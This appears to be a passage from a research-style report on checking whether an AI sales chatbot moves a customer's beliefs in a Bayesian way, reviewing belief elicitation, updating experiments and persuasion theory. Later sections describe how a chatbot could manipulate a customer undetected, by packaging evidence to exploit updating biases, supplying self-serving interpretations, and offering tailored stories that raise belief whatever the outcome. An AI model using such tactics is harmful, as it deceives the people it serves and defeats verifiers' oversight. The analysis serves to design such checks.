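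The same distortion would make a chatbot's influence look smaller than it was. If α is 0.2 for the customer, her stated 30% and 75% correspond to real beliefs of 25% and about 81%, and the likelihood ratio is 13 instead of 7. Zihlmann's correction estimates an average α by asking randomly chosen groups the question in different ways. It can't recover one customer's α, so it may be badly wrong about her even if it corrects the average for a thousand customers.

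### Drawing a belief, or inferring it from choices

A single percentage leaves out most of what a person believes about how many years the battery will take to pay for itself. She could instead draw a bar for each number of years, with taller bars for more likely ones. The verifier could then use the share of the total height in the first ten years as her prior that the battery will pay for itself within that time.

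*Plinko* (DiBerardino, Filipowicz and colleagues, 2022) used drawings like this in a computer game where a ball falls through pegs into one of 40 slots. Players drew where they expected balls to land before seeing any fall. To test whether the drawings reflected real expectations, the experimenters faked a computer crash with 30 students, gave them an unrelated reading task for about two minutes and asked them to draw their expectations again. A student's two drawings had an average similarity of 0.50, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same shape), compared with 0.33 for drawings paired at random.

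So the drawings reflect something about the individual, but 0.50 is far below 1 for drawings made only two minutes apart. The measure exaggerates the instability somewhat, because a small sideways shift in a jagged drawing lowers the score a lot, and students who drew smooth shapes usually reproduced them well. DiBerardino and colleagues say a proper test would leave hours or days between the drawings. *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions* (Crosetto and De Haan, 2022) tested several drawing and typing tools by giving people a distribution to enter. Tests like these can measure how accurately a tool records a belief, but not how stable the belief was.

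Psychologists can also infer priors without asking for probabilities. In iterated learning, a person sees some data and guesses what produced it. The experimenter generates new data from the guess, and the same person or the next participant guesses again. If every guess is a random draw from a Bayesian posterior, the influence of the first data fades and each hypothesis eventually comes up with a frequency equal to its prior probability. The method assumes that people follow Bayes' rule, which is what the verifier wants to test. When the guesses pass from person to person, the result is a prior for the group.

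In sampling with people, the experimenter offers a person two payback times, such as 8 years and 12 years, and asks which is more likely. The experimenter then pairs the one she picks with a new, randomly chosen one and asks again. If she chooses each option with a probability proportional to how likely she thinks it is, then over many choices the options she picks will be distributed according to her prior. But someone who always chose the more likely option would soon settle on one payback time and appear certain of it.

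### Being unsure of one's own prior

The customer might say 30% but feel that 10% or 50% would be about as reasonable. This uncertainty should not affect how a Bayesian responds to the message. If she thinks 10% and 50% are equally likely to be the right prior, her overall prior is 30%, and a likelihood ratio of 7 raises it to 75%, just as if she had been sure of 30%.

How much people change their beliefs depends on more than the prior they state. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, Chan, Charness and colleagues (2024) showed people a grid of 100 black and white squares for either a quarter of a second or up to 30 seconds, and asked for the chance that a randomly chosen square was white. They then gave people a clue about the square's colour. People who had only glimpsed the grid gave less weight to their prior and more to the clue. Two customers who both state a prior of 30% may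 therefore respond differently to the same message, and a verifier who records only that number won't know why.

Chan and colleagues measured confidence by offering people a choice between two bets. One paid if the person's answer was within 3 points of the truth, and the other paid with a known probability. The probability at which people switched to the second bet showed how confident they were. The first bet can be settled because the grid has a true proportion of white squares. The customer could not make the same bet about her prior for the battery, because nobody can say what that prior ought to have been.

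She may not have an average. If she believes only that the chance is between 20% and 40%, the likelihood ratio can be anywhere from 4.5 to 12, and better questions won't narrow that range. Giustinelli and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that some people round because they have only partial knowledge.

### Individuals and averages

None of these studies shows that a method can recover an individual's own belief to within 2 points. This would be hard to show, because a reported belief can be checked against a right answer only when the experimenter supplied the belief. The most accurate method tested is probably to ask a plain question and truthfully assure people that accuracy pays, without giving details of the payoffs. When Danz and colleagues used this method, students gave exactly the right number about four times out of five when it was not 50%. But that result may not carry over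 to customers, who would have to come up with a number rather than repeat one they had been given.

Averages over many people are easier to estimate if the errors are random. If 1,000 customers misstate their priors with a standard deviation of 10 points and no overall bias, the verifier can estimate the average prior to within about 0.6 points. But a bias toward 50% doesn't average out. When Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition without showing participants the payoffs, men rated their chances of coming first 15 points higher than women with similar performance. When participants could see the payoffs, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant.

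### When asking changes the answer

A customer who has never thought about payback times has no prior to report. She may make up 30% when the verifier asks, feel committed to it and read the chatbot's calculation more critically than she otherwise would. The verifier can check for this by asking a random half of the customers before the chat and everyone afterwards. If the two halves end up with different beliefs on average, the earlier question had an effect. This doesn't tell him how it affected any one person, because he can't observe the same person both with and without the question.

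Paying people for honest reports can change what they do as well as what they say. Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, study when a researcher can reward honest reports without distorting a decision the person is making at the same time. Suppose the verifier promises to pay the customer based on how accurately she forecasts whether her battery will pay for itself within ten years. If she doesn't buy a battery, she earns nothing because there is no forecast to score. The promise is a small subsidy for buying the battery, so it would interfere with the sales conversation the verifier is trying to assess.

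### Beliefs about several claims at once

A real conversation covers more than one claim. The customer may also have opinions about whether electricity prices will rise and whether the chatbot is honest, and the verifier needs to know how these opinions are connected.

Suppose she gives the battery a 30% chance of paying for itself and gives electricity prices a 50% chance of rising. Then she learns for certain that prices will rise. If she thinks the two claims are unrelated, she should stay at 30%. If she thinks the battery can pay for itself only if prices rise, she should move to 60%. Either response could be correct given the two priors she stated.

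A complete prior over n yes-or-no claims gives a probability to each of the 2ⁿ combinations of true and false. Since these probabilities must add up to 1, the verifier needs 2ⁿ − 1 of them, which is 7 for three claims, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Nobody could answer a million questions, and most people would have no considered opinion about most of the combinations.

A network of beliefs reduces the number of probabilities to elicit. If each of twenty claims depends directly on at most two others, 80 are enough. But somebody has to assume which claims depend on which in the customer's thinking. In the death penalty example, Alice's and Bob's beliefs moved apart because of a connection with expert opinion that a simpler network would have left out.

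### What a bet reveals

Scoring rules are a kind of bet, and a bet reveals a person's probability only if they value the winnings equally whether or not the claim is true. Economists call utility state-dependent when this condition fails. In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2023) gives the example of a woman whose paralysed husband might recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. But if money would be worth three times as much to her if he recovered, because he could enjoy it, the same indifference means she thinks his chance is 75%.

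More data on her bets would not help. The value of a bet depends on each state's probability multiplied by the utility of the payoff in that state, so an analyst can halve a state's probability, double the utility of its payoff and predict the same choices. Any belief that gives every state some probability fits all her bets if the analyst adjusts her utilities. The problem with likelihoods was similar, because only the product of prior odds and likelihood ratio was known.

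In the battery example, the claim is more likely to be true if electricity prices are high, and the customer may also be short of money then. If the prize would be worth twice as much to her if the claim is true than if it is false, the binarized rule leads her to state twice her real odds. A stated prior of 30% then means a real belief of about 18%.

However, this error may not matter for the candidate guarantee. If the verifier elicits her posterior in the same way and the prize is still worth twice as much to her when the claim is true, her prior and posterior log odds are both too high by 0.69, and the errors cancel when the verifier takes the difference. They no longer cancel if the conversation changes what she has at stake. For example, if she buys the battery, which protects her from high prices, and so now values the prize equally whether or not the claim is true, the measured change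 in her log odds will be too small by 0.69.

An additional question can at least show whether someone overstated or understated a probability, though not by how much. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) uses an action that makes the claim more likely, such as a donation to a candidate whose chance of winning the person is estimating. After stating a probability under the binarized rule, she chooses between two coin tosses. The first results in either both the prize and the donation or neither, and the second results in exactly one of them. Choosing the first means that she overstated the candidate's chances, and choosing the second means that she understated them.

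Tsakas's later method can recover the belief itself by asking about something in which the person has no separate stake. In the example, the husband has a 50% chance of receiving an experimental drug and otherwise gets a placebo. His wife cares whether he recovers, but for a given outcome she doesn't care which treatment he had, so her bets on the treatment are reliable when they are conditional on the outcome. Suppose she would put 60% on the drug if he recovered and 40% if he didn't. These average to 50% only if she gives him a 50% chance of recovery overall. Bayes' rule then gives a 40% chance of recovery with the placebo, which is what she would have believed his chance to be without the trial.

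The estimate is very sensitive to errors in what she reports. If she says 62% instead of 60%, the estimate falls from 40% to about 35%, an error in log odds that exceeds the guarantee's tolerance of 0.2.

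## Can a person's reading of the evidence be elicited, or fixed by design?

Even if the verifier measured the customer's prior exactly, he still wouldn't know her likelihoods. He could ask her about those too, or test how she reacts to evidence whose strength he has chosen.

### Questions about messages

Suppose the verifier sorts the chatbot's payback calculations into favourable and unfavourable ones. Before the chat, he could ask the customer any of these questions:

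| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| If the battery will pay for itself, how likely is the chatbot to show you a favourable calculation? | 70% |
| If it won't, how likely is the chatbot to show you one? | 10% |
| How likely are you to see a favourable calculation at all? | 28% |
| What would you believe after a favourable one? | 75% |
| What would you believe after an unfavourable one? | 12.5% |

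The first two answers are her likelihoods, whose ratio is 7. For a Bayesian, the prior of 30% and these likelihoods determine the other three answers, so the verifier can use them to check whether she is consistent. Someone who starts at 30% and would move to either 75% or 12.5% must give a favourable calculation a probability of (30 − 12.5)/(75 − 12.5), or 28%. If she says 60%, her answers are inconsistent.

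The likelihood questions are hard to answer. Libgober (2023), in *Identifying Wisdom (of the Crowd)*, gives an example from earlier work by Prelec and colleagues. People can easily estimate how likely it is that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and how many other people think it is. They find it harder to estimate how many would think so if it really were the capital. Similarly, the customer would have to imagine the same sales chatbot dealing with two kinds of household, which she has probably never done.

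The customer may find it easier to say what she would believe after each message, but people can be wrong about how they will react. In Lilley and Wheaton's experiment, people who were given real facts changed their views less than other participants predicted they themselves would if the same facts were true. If the customer forecasts 60% and ends at 75%, the chatbot may have influenced her improperly, or she may have made a poor forecast.

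The question about how much she expected the message gives the verifier a test that doesn't need her likelihoods. As we saw earlier, a Bayesian's prior is the average of her beliefs with and without the message, weighted by how probable she thought the message was. This limits how far the message can move her:

| Probability she gave the message | Highest possible posterior from 30% | Lowest possible posterior from 30% |
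|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 0% |
| 40% | 75% | 0% |
| 60% | 50% | 0% |
| 90% | 33% | 22% |

If she gave the message a probability of 60%, she can move from 30% to at most 50% under Bayes' rule. A move to 75% would fail the own-model standard whatever her likelihoods were.

Since any exact wording is improbable, the verifier has to ask about a class of messages, and the limit applies to the average posterior over that class. Suppose the 60% probability that the customer assigns to favourable calculations consists of 20% for calculations based on her own electricity bills and 40% for generic ones. Bayes' rule allows her to reach 75% after the first kind and 37.5% after the second, because these average to 50% when weighted by their probabilities. The verifier therefore needs classes broad enough for people to have expectations about them, but narrow enough that no other detail of the message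 affects what people conclude.

He could also ask before each reply what kind of reply she expects. According to *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, Fudenberg and Lanzani (2026) have worked out when such forecasts are consistent with Bayesian learning about an unknown but stable process with independent signals. A chatbot that adapts its replies to the customer is not such a process.

### Asking what other customers believe

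Libgober shows how to recover people's likelihoods by asking them what they think others believe. Suppose many customers share a prior and a model of the evidence, and each chats separately with the chatbot. Those who see a favourable calculation end at 75%, and the rest end at 12.5%. The verifier asks each customer what share of the others they expect ended at 75%. If they are Bayesians, the first group will say 55% and the second 17.5%.

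Let x be the probability of a favourable calculation if the battery pays off, and y the probability if it doesn't. Each group's answer averages x and y using that group's own belief:

0.75x + 0.25y = 0.55

0.125x + 0.875y = 0.175

The solution gives the likelihoods, x = 0.7 and y = 0.1. The prior follows from the martingale property, which requires it to equal the average of the two posteriors, 75% and 12.5%, weighted by the message probabilities that the prior implies. Only a prior of 30% satisfies this. So questions asked after the chat can reveal both the prior and the likelihoods, although the posteriors alone would be consistent with any prior between 12.5% and 75%.

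The method is sensitive to errors. If the first group says 60% instead of 55%, the estimated likelihood ratio rises from 7 to about 8.6, which is as large an error as the guarantee tolerates (0.2). The method also depends heavily on the assumption that people share a prior. Libgober shows that if people who receive different signals can also have different priors, any set of answers about other people's beliefs can be explained. Because the calculation assumes Bayes' rule, it can test the rule only if the verifier can compare the results with something else, such as a prior he elicited before the chat.

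### Evidence of known strength

Experimenters usually avoid these questions by telling participants how the evidence arises. *Belief updating* did this with urns of known contents, and its formula is a version of the standard regression for such data, which the economist David Grether introduced in 1980:

log posterior odds = a + δ × log prior odds + γ × log likelihood ratio

For a Bayesian, a is 0 and both δ and γ are 1. A δ below 1 means the person gives too little weight to the prior, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. A γ below 1 means the person underreacts to the evidence, and a γ above 1 means they overreact.

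An experimenter who knows the prior and the likelihood ratio, and varies them independently, can estimate both weights with the regression. One observation isn't enough, because different pairs of weights can fit it. The customer's move from 30% to 75% after evidence with a likelihood ratio of 7 fits the Bayesian weights of 1 and 1. It also fits a weight of 0 on the prior (δ) and 0.56 on the evidence (γ), which would mean she ignored her prior and gave the evidence about half the weight it deserved.

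If the likelihood ratio is unknown, more observations of the same message do not help, because γ and the log likelihood ratio appear only as a product. A γ of 1 with a ratio of 7 predicts the same beliefs as a γ of 0.5 with a ratio of 49. Once the verifier knows the ratio, he can check the candidate guarantee without estimating any weights, by subtracting the log likelihood ratio from the observed change in log odds.

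Giving evidence a weight below 1 is not necessarily a mistake. *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating* (2024) points out that some statisticians and machine-learning researchers recommend giving full weight to the prior but less to the likelihood, in case their model of the data is wrong. A customer who discounts what a sales chatbot tells her may be taking the same precaution.

*Who is More Bayesian* reanalyses experiments that test how closely people follow Bayes' rule when they know all the odds. Students saw balls drawn from one of two bingo cages, knowing what each cage contained and how likely the experimenter was to have chosen it. Their decisions were, on average, more than 96% as successful as perfectly Bayesian ones, although individuals varied a lot. But decision success is a lenient measure for our purposes, because someone who should be 90% sure of a cage makes the right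 choice with any belief above 50%.

In a study of weak and strong signals, Augenblick and colleagues told 500 people that a computer had picked one of two decks of cards, each with a 50% chance, and showed them a card from it. The card's likelihood ratio took 16 values, from about 1.02 to about 20. Everyone starts at 50%, so the log prior odds are zero, δ drops out, and only the reaction to the card remains.

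On average, people treated a log likelihood ratio of S as if it were about

0.88 × S^0.76

People overreacted to a card that should have moved them from 50% to less than 64%, and underreacted to one that should have moved them further. The 64% threshold corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. They treated the weakest evidence as twice as strong as it was. People who did better on a short test of careful reasoning made smaller errors in both directions.

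When evidence is strong, this underreaction exceeds the candidate guarantee's tolerance of 0.2. The formula turns a likelihood ratio of 7 into a perceived ratio of about 4.3, so a typical participant who gave her prior full weight would go from 30% to only 65%, an error of about 0.49 in log odds. By the same formula, the guarantee would fail whenever the likelihood ratio was above about 3.4, even though the decks involve no sales pitch and the participants know exactly how the cards were drawn. A usable guarantee would need a much larger tolerance for strong evidence, or would have to compare people's reactions to the AI with their reactions to neutral evidence of the same strength.

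A chatbot could also exploit the pattern by choosing whether to present one strong piece of evidence or many weak ones. Ten independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 1.22 are together about as strong as one piece with a ratio of 7.4, and either should raise the customer's belief from 30% to 76%. If the formula applied to each piece separately, the single strong piece would raise it to 66% and the ten weak ones to 85%. The real difference may well be smaller, because participants who saw several cards at once underreacted to the number of cards.

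### More than one number per belief

Gonzalez-Fernandez (2026) argues in *Belief Bias Identification* that a single stated probability often gives too little information to tell one updating error from another, even when the likelihoods are known. In the experiment, participants reported a whole distribution of beliefs about the percentage of red balls in an urn, before and after seeing more draws.

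For example, suppose the customer wants to know what share of homes like hers recover the cost of a battery. Her prior is what she would believe if she had seen ten such homes and three of them did. The chatbot then truthfully reports on five more homes, chosen at random, four of which recovered the cost. A Bayesian with her prior would estimate 7 out of 15, or 47%.

In Gonzalez-Fernandez's model, a person who gives the new evidence double weight and a person who gives the prior half weight both end at 55%. But the first is as certain as someone who has seen 20 homes, while the second is only as certain as someone who has seen 11. A verifier can therefore tell them apart after a single update by asking each for their full distribution.

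The errors a study finds still depend on which errors its model allows. When Gonzalez-Fernandez's model allowed only for errors in how people weight the evidence and the prior, participants as a group seemed to overreact to evidence and neglect the prior. When the model allowed more kinds of error, the overreaction disappeared but the neglect of the prior remained. The most common error among individuals was the hot-hand fallacy, which here means reading too much into a streak.

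### Messages designed to test people

Thaler, who worked on the card experiment with Augenblick, also designed a test of political bias in which the prior cancels out. Participants first guess a number, such as a crime statistic, choosing a value that they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. They then see a message saying that the truth is above or below their guess. The message is equally likely to come from a source that always tells the truth or from one that never does. Participants then judge how likely it is that the message came from the truthful source.

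Since the participant thinks "above" and "below" are equally likely to be true, she should expect either source to say "above" half the time. The message therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence about its source, so she should stay at 50%. Thaler found that people trusted a message more when it favoured their own party.

In the battery example, the customer might give 12 years as her middle estimate of the payback time. If she then trusts "less than 12 years" more than "more than 12 years", a wish to buy the battery may be affecting her judgement. The verifier doesn't have to know the rest of her prior, but the middle estimate must match what she believes. If she actually thinks there is a 60% chance that payback takes less than 12 years, a Bayesian in her position would also trust that message more, giving it a 60% chance of coming from the truthful source. The test shows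 only how she judges these constructed messages, so the verifier can't use it to certify a real conversation.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Detection via Signaling*, infer how people update from what they do. Their model describes someone who is reluctant to change her mind:

belief = w × prior + (1 − w) × Bayesian posterior

A Bayesian has a w of 0, and someone who never changes her mind has a w of 1. The experimenter knows the true state, the person's prior and her payoffs. He chooses and announces a rule for sending messages that would make a person with a particular w indifferent between two actions.

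Suppose a customer starts with a 30% belief that the battery will pay off and buys whenever her belief is above 50%, and the experimenter wants to know whether her w is above or below 0.4. The rule is to say "good" whenever the battery will pay off, and 25% of the time when it won't. On hearing "good", a Bayesian would raise her belief to 63%. Someone with a w of 0.4 would only go to 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 63%, or about 50%. So if the customer buys after hearing "good", her w is at most 0.4, and if she declines, it is at least 0.4. "Good" comes up 47% of the time, so the test takes about two rounds on average. Repeating it with other thresholds can narrow down w to any precision. Chen and colleagues prove that no other procedure would take fewer rounds in this example, and they show how to compute the best rule efficiently when there are more states and actions.

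The test uses choices instead of reported beliefs, but it assumes that the experimenter already knows the customer's prior and payoffs and that she believes the announced rule. It is also designed to find people who react too little, so it misses a customer who overreacts. If her belief rises to 90% when she hears "good", she buys the battery, just as a Bayesian would. A verifier could detect overreaction by changing the rule so that "good" brings a Bayesian's belief to only 45%, because a customer who then bought the battery would have reacted too strongly.

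### Recovering the prior and the likelihoods together

Psychologists who study perception also try to infer hidden priors and likelihoods. *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception* (Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar, 2014) warns that different combinations of priors, likelihoods and loss functions can produce indistinguishable behaviour, and proposes a way to test when this happens.

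Consider someone who judges the lengths of lines she sees only briefly. Experience leads her to expect lines of about 10 cm, with a standard deviation of σ₀, and her eyesight adds random error with a standard deviation of σ. If both have bell-shaped distributions, Bayes' rule gives what she sees a weight of

σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ²)

If her average answer for a 14 cm line is 12 cm, the weight is a half and σ₀ must equal σ, but both could be 1 cm or both could be 3 cm. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) found this trade-off when estimating the two quantities from simulated data. Fixing one at its true value made the estimates much more accurate. In a real experiment, a separate test of the person's perception could provide that value.

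Another solution is to vary the noise so that the two explanations predict different answers. Suppose the experimenter blurs the lines, adding error with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and the person takes this into account. If σ₀ and σ were both 1 cm, the weight falls to 1/6, and her average answer drops to 10.7 cm. If they were both 3 cm, the weight falls only to 9/22, and her average answer is 11.6 cm.

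Wei and Hahn (2024), in *The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision*, examined the limits of this kind of inference. *Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition* reports that, under broad conditions, both the prior and the likelihoods can in principle be recovered without knowing either in advance. In practice, reliable recovery often requires data collected at several noise levels.

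It would be hard to do the same with a sales chat. A person can judge hundreds of lines without her eyesight changing much, but she won't read the same payback calculation hundreds of times as if it were new. Her model of the chatbot may also change with every reply. The closest thing to varying the noise would be to vary the AI's accuracy and tell people how accurate it is, which works only if people respond to what they are told.

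### Advice from an AI of known accuracy

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid have tested whether people do. In their experiment, reported in the July 2026 version of *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, 377 Americans each looked at 160 photographs of faces and stated the probability that the person in each was over 21. An AI assistant then said either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could change their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of priors and posteriors.

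The researchers told 189 participants nothing about the AI's accuracy and told the other 188 that it was right about 76% of the time. With every recommendation, the second group also saw that the AI says "over" for about 83% of people over 21 and "under" for about 70% of people under 21. These rates are the likelihoods, which the battery customer lacks.

It made little difference. Both groups changed their beliefs in much the same way, and across all participants the answer stayed the same 79% of the time. When people did move, they nearly always moved toward the AI's recommendation, but the size of the change didn't follow Bayes' rule. "Over" has a likelihood ratio of about 2.75, so a Bayesian who relied only on the published rates would change her mind most when she started near the middle. Participants changed most when the AI contradicted a belief they had been nearly sure of:

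| Belief before the AI said "over" | Average belief afterwards | Bayesian belief with a ratio of 2.75 | Ratio that would explain the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 32% | 7% | 18 |
| 45% | 53% | 69% | 1.4 |

The first row is for people who started at 10% or below, whose average belief was 2.5%. The second is for people who started between 40% and 50%, with 45% as the midpoint. The 18 is only a rough figure, because these are group averages and small reporting errors near 0% change the ratio a lot. Even so, the same two words from the same AI seem to have affected people very differently depending on where they started.

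The researchers compared three models of how people used the recommendation. The last column shows how much of the predictable variation in beliefs each model captured when fitted to everyone's data together.

| Model | What the person does | Variation captured |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-Bayesian | Follows Grether's regression | 42% |
| Contraction rule | Moves a fixed part of the way toward a belief typical of the recommendation | 91% |
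| Weighted inertial updating | Stays put if she already agrees, and otherwise moves part of the way to 50% | 91% |

Weighted inertial updating did as well as the contraction rule, though it has one adjustable number and the contraction rule has four. That number was 0.56, so someone at 10% who hears "over" moves 56% of the way to 50%, ending at about 32%. Someone at 60% doesn't move. Kovach and Tserenjigmid helped develop this model, but they also tested it on data they had not used to fit it, and it still beat the quasi-Bayesian model. The results for individuals were more mixed, with the quasi-Bayesian model the best of the three for 38% of participants, more than either of the other two.

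The participants may still have followed Bayes' rule under their own models of the evidence. The quasi-Bayesian model assumes that, once we know whether someone is over 21, the AI's recommendation is independent of what the participant saw in the photograph. But the AI and the participant judged the same photograph, and a participant who thinks the AI makes mistakes on the same faces as she does should give its agreement less weight than the published rates imply. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* notes that if she can have a different likelihood for each photograph, Bayes' rule can explain any change in a belief that starts strictly between 0% and 100%.

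The researchers argue that the large moves away from extreme priors conflict with the one remaining restriction, that a belief of exactly 0% or 100% can't change. But a reported 0% may really mean 0.5%, and a likelihood ratio of about 93 would raise that to 32%. A ratio that high would be strange for an AI that is right three times out of four, but it doesn't contradict Bayes' rule.

The same difficulty would arise with the battery. A developer might publish how often the chatbot gives favourable calculations to households for which a battery pays off. But the customer needs to know how often it does so for households with a shaded roof and low electricity bills, given everything she has already read about batteries. If the chatbot took its figures from a brochure she has seen, its calculation should hardly change her view, even if the chatbot is accurate on average.

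### Whether people believe the published figures

Participants who were told the AI's accuracy did not necessarily accept it. When the researchers asked at the end how often the AI had been right, the average answer was 68% in the informed group and 67% in the uninformed group. The true figure for these photographs was 76%. Individual answers were off by an average of about 14 points in the informed group and 18 in the uninformed group. Informed participants may have doubted the figure, forgotten it, or trusted their own impressions more. Nobody paid them for accuracy on this question, and they never learned the right answers for the photographs, so they had little to base an impression on.

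*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* offers a model of such doubts. The person thinks that the announced process produced the message with probability τ, and that some other process did with probability 1 − τ. She then applies Bayes' rule to the mixture:

likelihood she uses = τ × announced likelihood + (1 − τ) × likelihood under her alternative

Suppose a verifier tells the customer that the chatbot shows a favourable calculation with probability 70% if the battery pays off and 10% if it doesn't. The customer gives this an 80% chance of being true, and otherwise expects the chatbot to show everybody a favourable calculation. Her likelihoods are then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2, or 76%, and 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2, or 28%. The likelihood ratio falls from 7 to 2.7, so a favourable calculation raises her probability that the battery pays off from 30% to only 54%. A verifier who didn't know about her doubts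 would conclude that she had underreacted.

The model also suggests a way to detect distrust. If she trusted the announced process completely, only the ratio of the likelihoods would matter to her. If she has doubts, how rare the message is also matters. The paper compares a text message from a relative asking for money with the same message from an acquaintance. Both requests are twice as likely if the sender really needs money, but the acquaintance would almost never ask, so the acquaintance's request is probably a scam.

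A verifier could apply this by announcing different probabilities to different customers:

| Announced likelihoods | Posterior with full trust | Posterior with 80% trust |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 10% | 75% | 54% |
| 7% and 1% | 75% | 35% |

A customer who merely gives all evidence too little weight would react the same way in both cases, while one who distrusts the announcement would react less to the rarer message. Under the model's assumptions, enough variation of this kind lets the verifier identify both how much a customer trusts the announcement and her alternative process. But the model assumes that her trust and her alternative process stay the same whatever the verifier announces, and an announcement that sounds implausible could make her more suspicious.

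This kind of doubt seems common even in laboratories. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* describes an experiment by Hu (2026) in which 95% of participants behaved as if they were not completely confident in the process the experimenter had explained.

### Measuring the AI instead of the person

The AI's true likelihoods are much easier to obtain, because a developer can run the system as often as needed. The face experiment could use exact rates for its 160 photographs because the researchers had the AI's recommendation for each one.

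A sales chatbot would need more runs. To estimate the log of the ratio between likelihoods of 70% and 10% to within 0.1, a developer would have to run the chatbot on about 3,600 households for which the battery pays off and as many for which it doesn't. The number is this large mostly because of the 10%, since rarer messages take more runs to measure. The developer would also have to know which households the battery pays off for, perhaps from records of older installations, and decide which messages to count as the same.

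Under the true-model standard, the verifier can put this measured ratio directly into the candidate guarantee. The ratio has no direct use under the own-model standard, because it describes the chatbot, not what the customer thinks of it. Publishing the figures would make the two standards agree if customers understood and believed the figures and could adjust them to their own circumstances. But the participants who saw the AI's rates with every recommendation changed their beliefs in much the same way as those who never saw them.

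## What if the AI shapes how the evidence is read?

A customer's prior is fixed before the chatbot sends its first message, even if the verifier doesn't know what it is. But her likelihoods can change during the conversation, because the chatbot can tell her what the evidence means. This is worse than missing data, since the system under test can alter the likelihoods the verifier needs to judge it.

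Suppose the customer in the battery example knows that a battery cut her neighbour's electricity bill by a third last winter. She thinks she would have a 50% chance of hearing about a saving like that if a battery would pay for itself in her house, and a 30% chance if it wouldn't. By Bayes' rule, the saving raises her belief that a battery would pay for itself from 30% to 42%. The chatbot then tells her that such savings always turn up where batteries pay off, and only one time in seven where they don't. If she accepts this, the same saving raises her belief from 30% to 75%, even though the chatbot has told her nothing new about her neighbour's bill.

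If the verifier asks for her likelihoods before the chat, she gives him a ratio of 1.7. Her move to 75% is then about 1.4 larger in log odds than that ratio justifies, which is seven times the tolerance of 0.2. If he asks after the chat, she gives him the chatbot's ratio of 7, and her move meets the own-model standard exactly.

He could insist on the earlier answer, but then every useful explanation would count as manipulation. A patient who can't interpret a test result needs a doctor to explain it, and a good chatbot might do the same for someone puzzled by an electricity bill.

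### Stories that fit the facts

Why would she accept the chatbot's explanation? Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, propose an answer. Their persuader can't change the facts and can only offer a model of the evidence, meaning a set of likelihoods for facts the listener already knows. The listener adopts the offered model if it makes those facts at least as probable as her own model does, given her prior. She then updates by Bayes' rule using the model she has adopted. The probability that a model gives the facts is its fit:

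fit = prior × P(facts if the claim is true) + (1 − prior) × P(facts if it is false)

Here are four ways for the customer to read her neighbour's saving:

| Reading | Probability if the battery pays off | Probability if it doesn't | Fit | Her belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own | 50% | 30% | 36% | 42% |
| "This proves a battery will pay off" | 100% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| "This is a strong sign that it will" | 100% | 14% | 40% | 75% |
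| "Everybody gets savings like this" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% |

She rejects the second reading because it fits the saving worse than her own does. She thinks good batteries are fairly rare, so if only good batteries produced such savings, this one would be more surprising than it is under her own reading. She would accept the third or the fourth reading.

The table shows a trade-off between how well a reading fits the evidence and how far it moves her belief. As with single messages, if a Bayesian's belief rises, the probability she gave the evidence was at most her prior divided by her posterior. A reading that takes her from 30% to 75% can therefore have a fit of at most 40%. Her own reading has a fit of 36%, so with a reading that fits at least as well, the chatbot can take her no higher than 0.30/0.36, or 83%. If her own reading had a fit of 50%, the limit would be 60%.

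Schwartzstein and Sunderam illustrate the limit with an example from basketball. Nobody can use one made free throw to convince you that a player is the next LeBron James, because far more players can make a free throw than can play like James.

This limit soon disappears as facts accumulate. Suppose a second neighbour had the same saving, and the customer treats the two savings as independent evidence. Her own reading now gives the pair a probability of only 14%. The claim that they prove a battery will pay off still gives them a probability of 30%, so she adopts it and becomes certain. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove more generally that extra facts help the persuader if they are open to interpretation, but constrain him if everyone agrees on what they mean.

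Already having the true model doesn't necessarily protect the listener either. In another of their examples, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor initially considers every success rate equally likely and correctly assumes that the rate never changed, so she gives the next company a 57% chance of success. The persuader tells her that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count, which raises the chance to 80%. She adopts this false model because it fits the record better: the record has a probability of 8.3% under it, compared with 1.7% under the true model. It fits better because the persuader chose it after seeing the record.

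The theory assumes a listener who doesn't come up with new readings herself and ignores the persuader's motives. Taken literally, the rule would even have the customer accept that savings like her neighbour's happen only where batteries fail to pay off, because that reading has a fit of 70%. Most people would reject it as absurd. Schwartzstein and Sunderam allow for this by limiting the readings a listener is willing to consider, and they find that their main results hold qualitatively when listeners are more sceptical of biased persuaders. But a verifier who wanted to use the theory would have to know which readings a customer would consider, and he can't observe that either.

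### A story for every outcome

A chatbot may have to speak before the evidence arrives. Suppose the customer is about to get a price from an installer, and the chatbot can neither see nor influence that price. *Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024) shows that a persuader in this position can offer several stories and let the evidence determine which one the listener adopts.

The chatbot might tell the customer that installers quote low prices for houses that suit a battery. It might also tell her that a high price is the sign of a properly designed system, the kind that pays off. In the first story, a battery that will pay off always gets a low quote, and any other battery gets one 43% of the time. The second story has the same numbers with high and low reversed. If the quote is low, the first story fits better (60% against 40%), so she adopts it, and her belief that the battery will pay off moves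 to 50%. If the quote is high, she adopts the second story and also moves to 50%.

A Bayesian with a single model of the quotes could not become more confident no matter which quote arrived. But a verifier who looks at one customer sees only one quote and one story, and the customer has updated correctly given that story. The verifier could notice the problem only by comparing customers who received different quotes.

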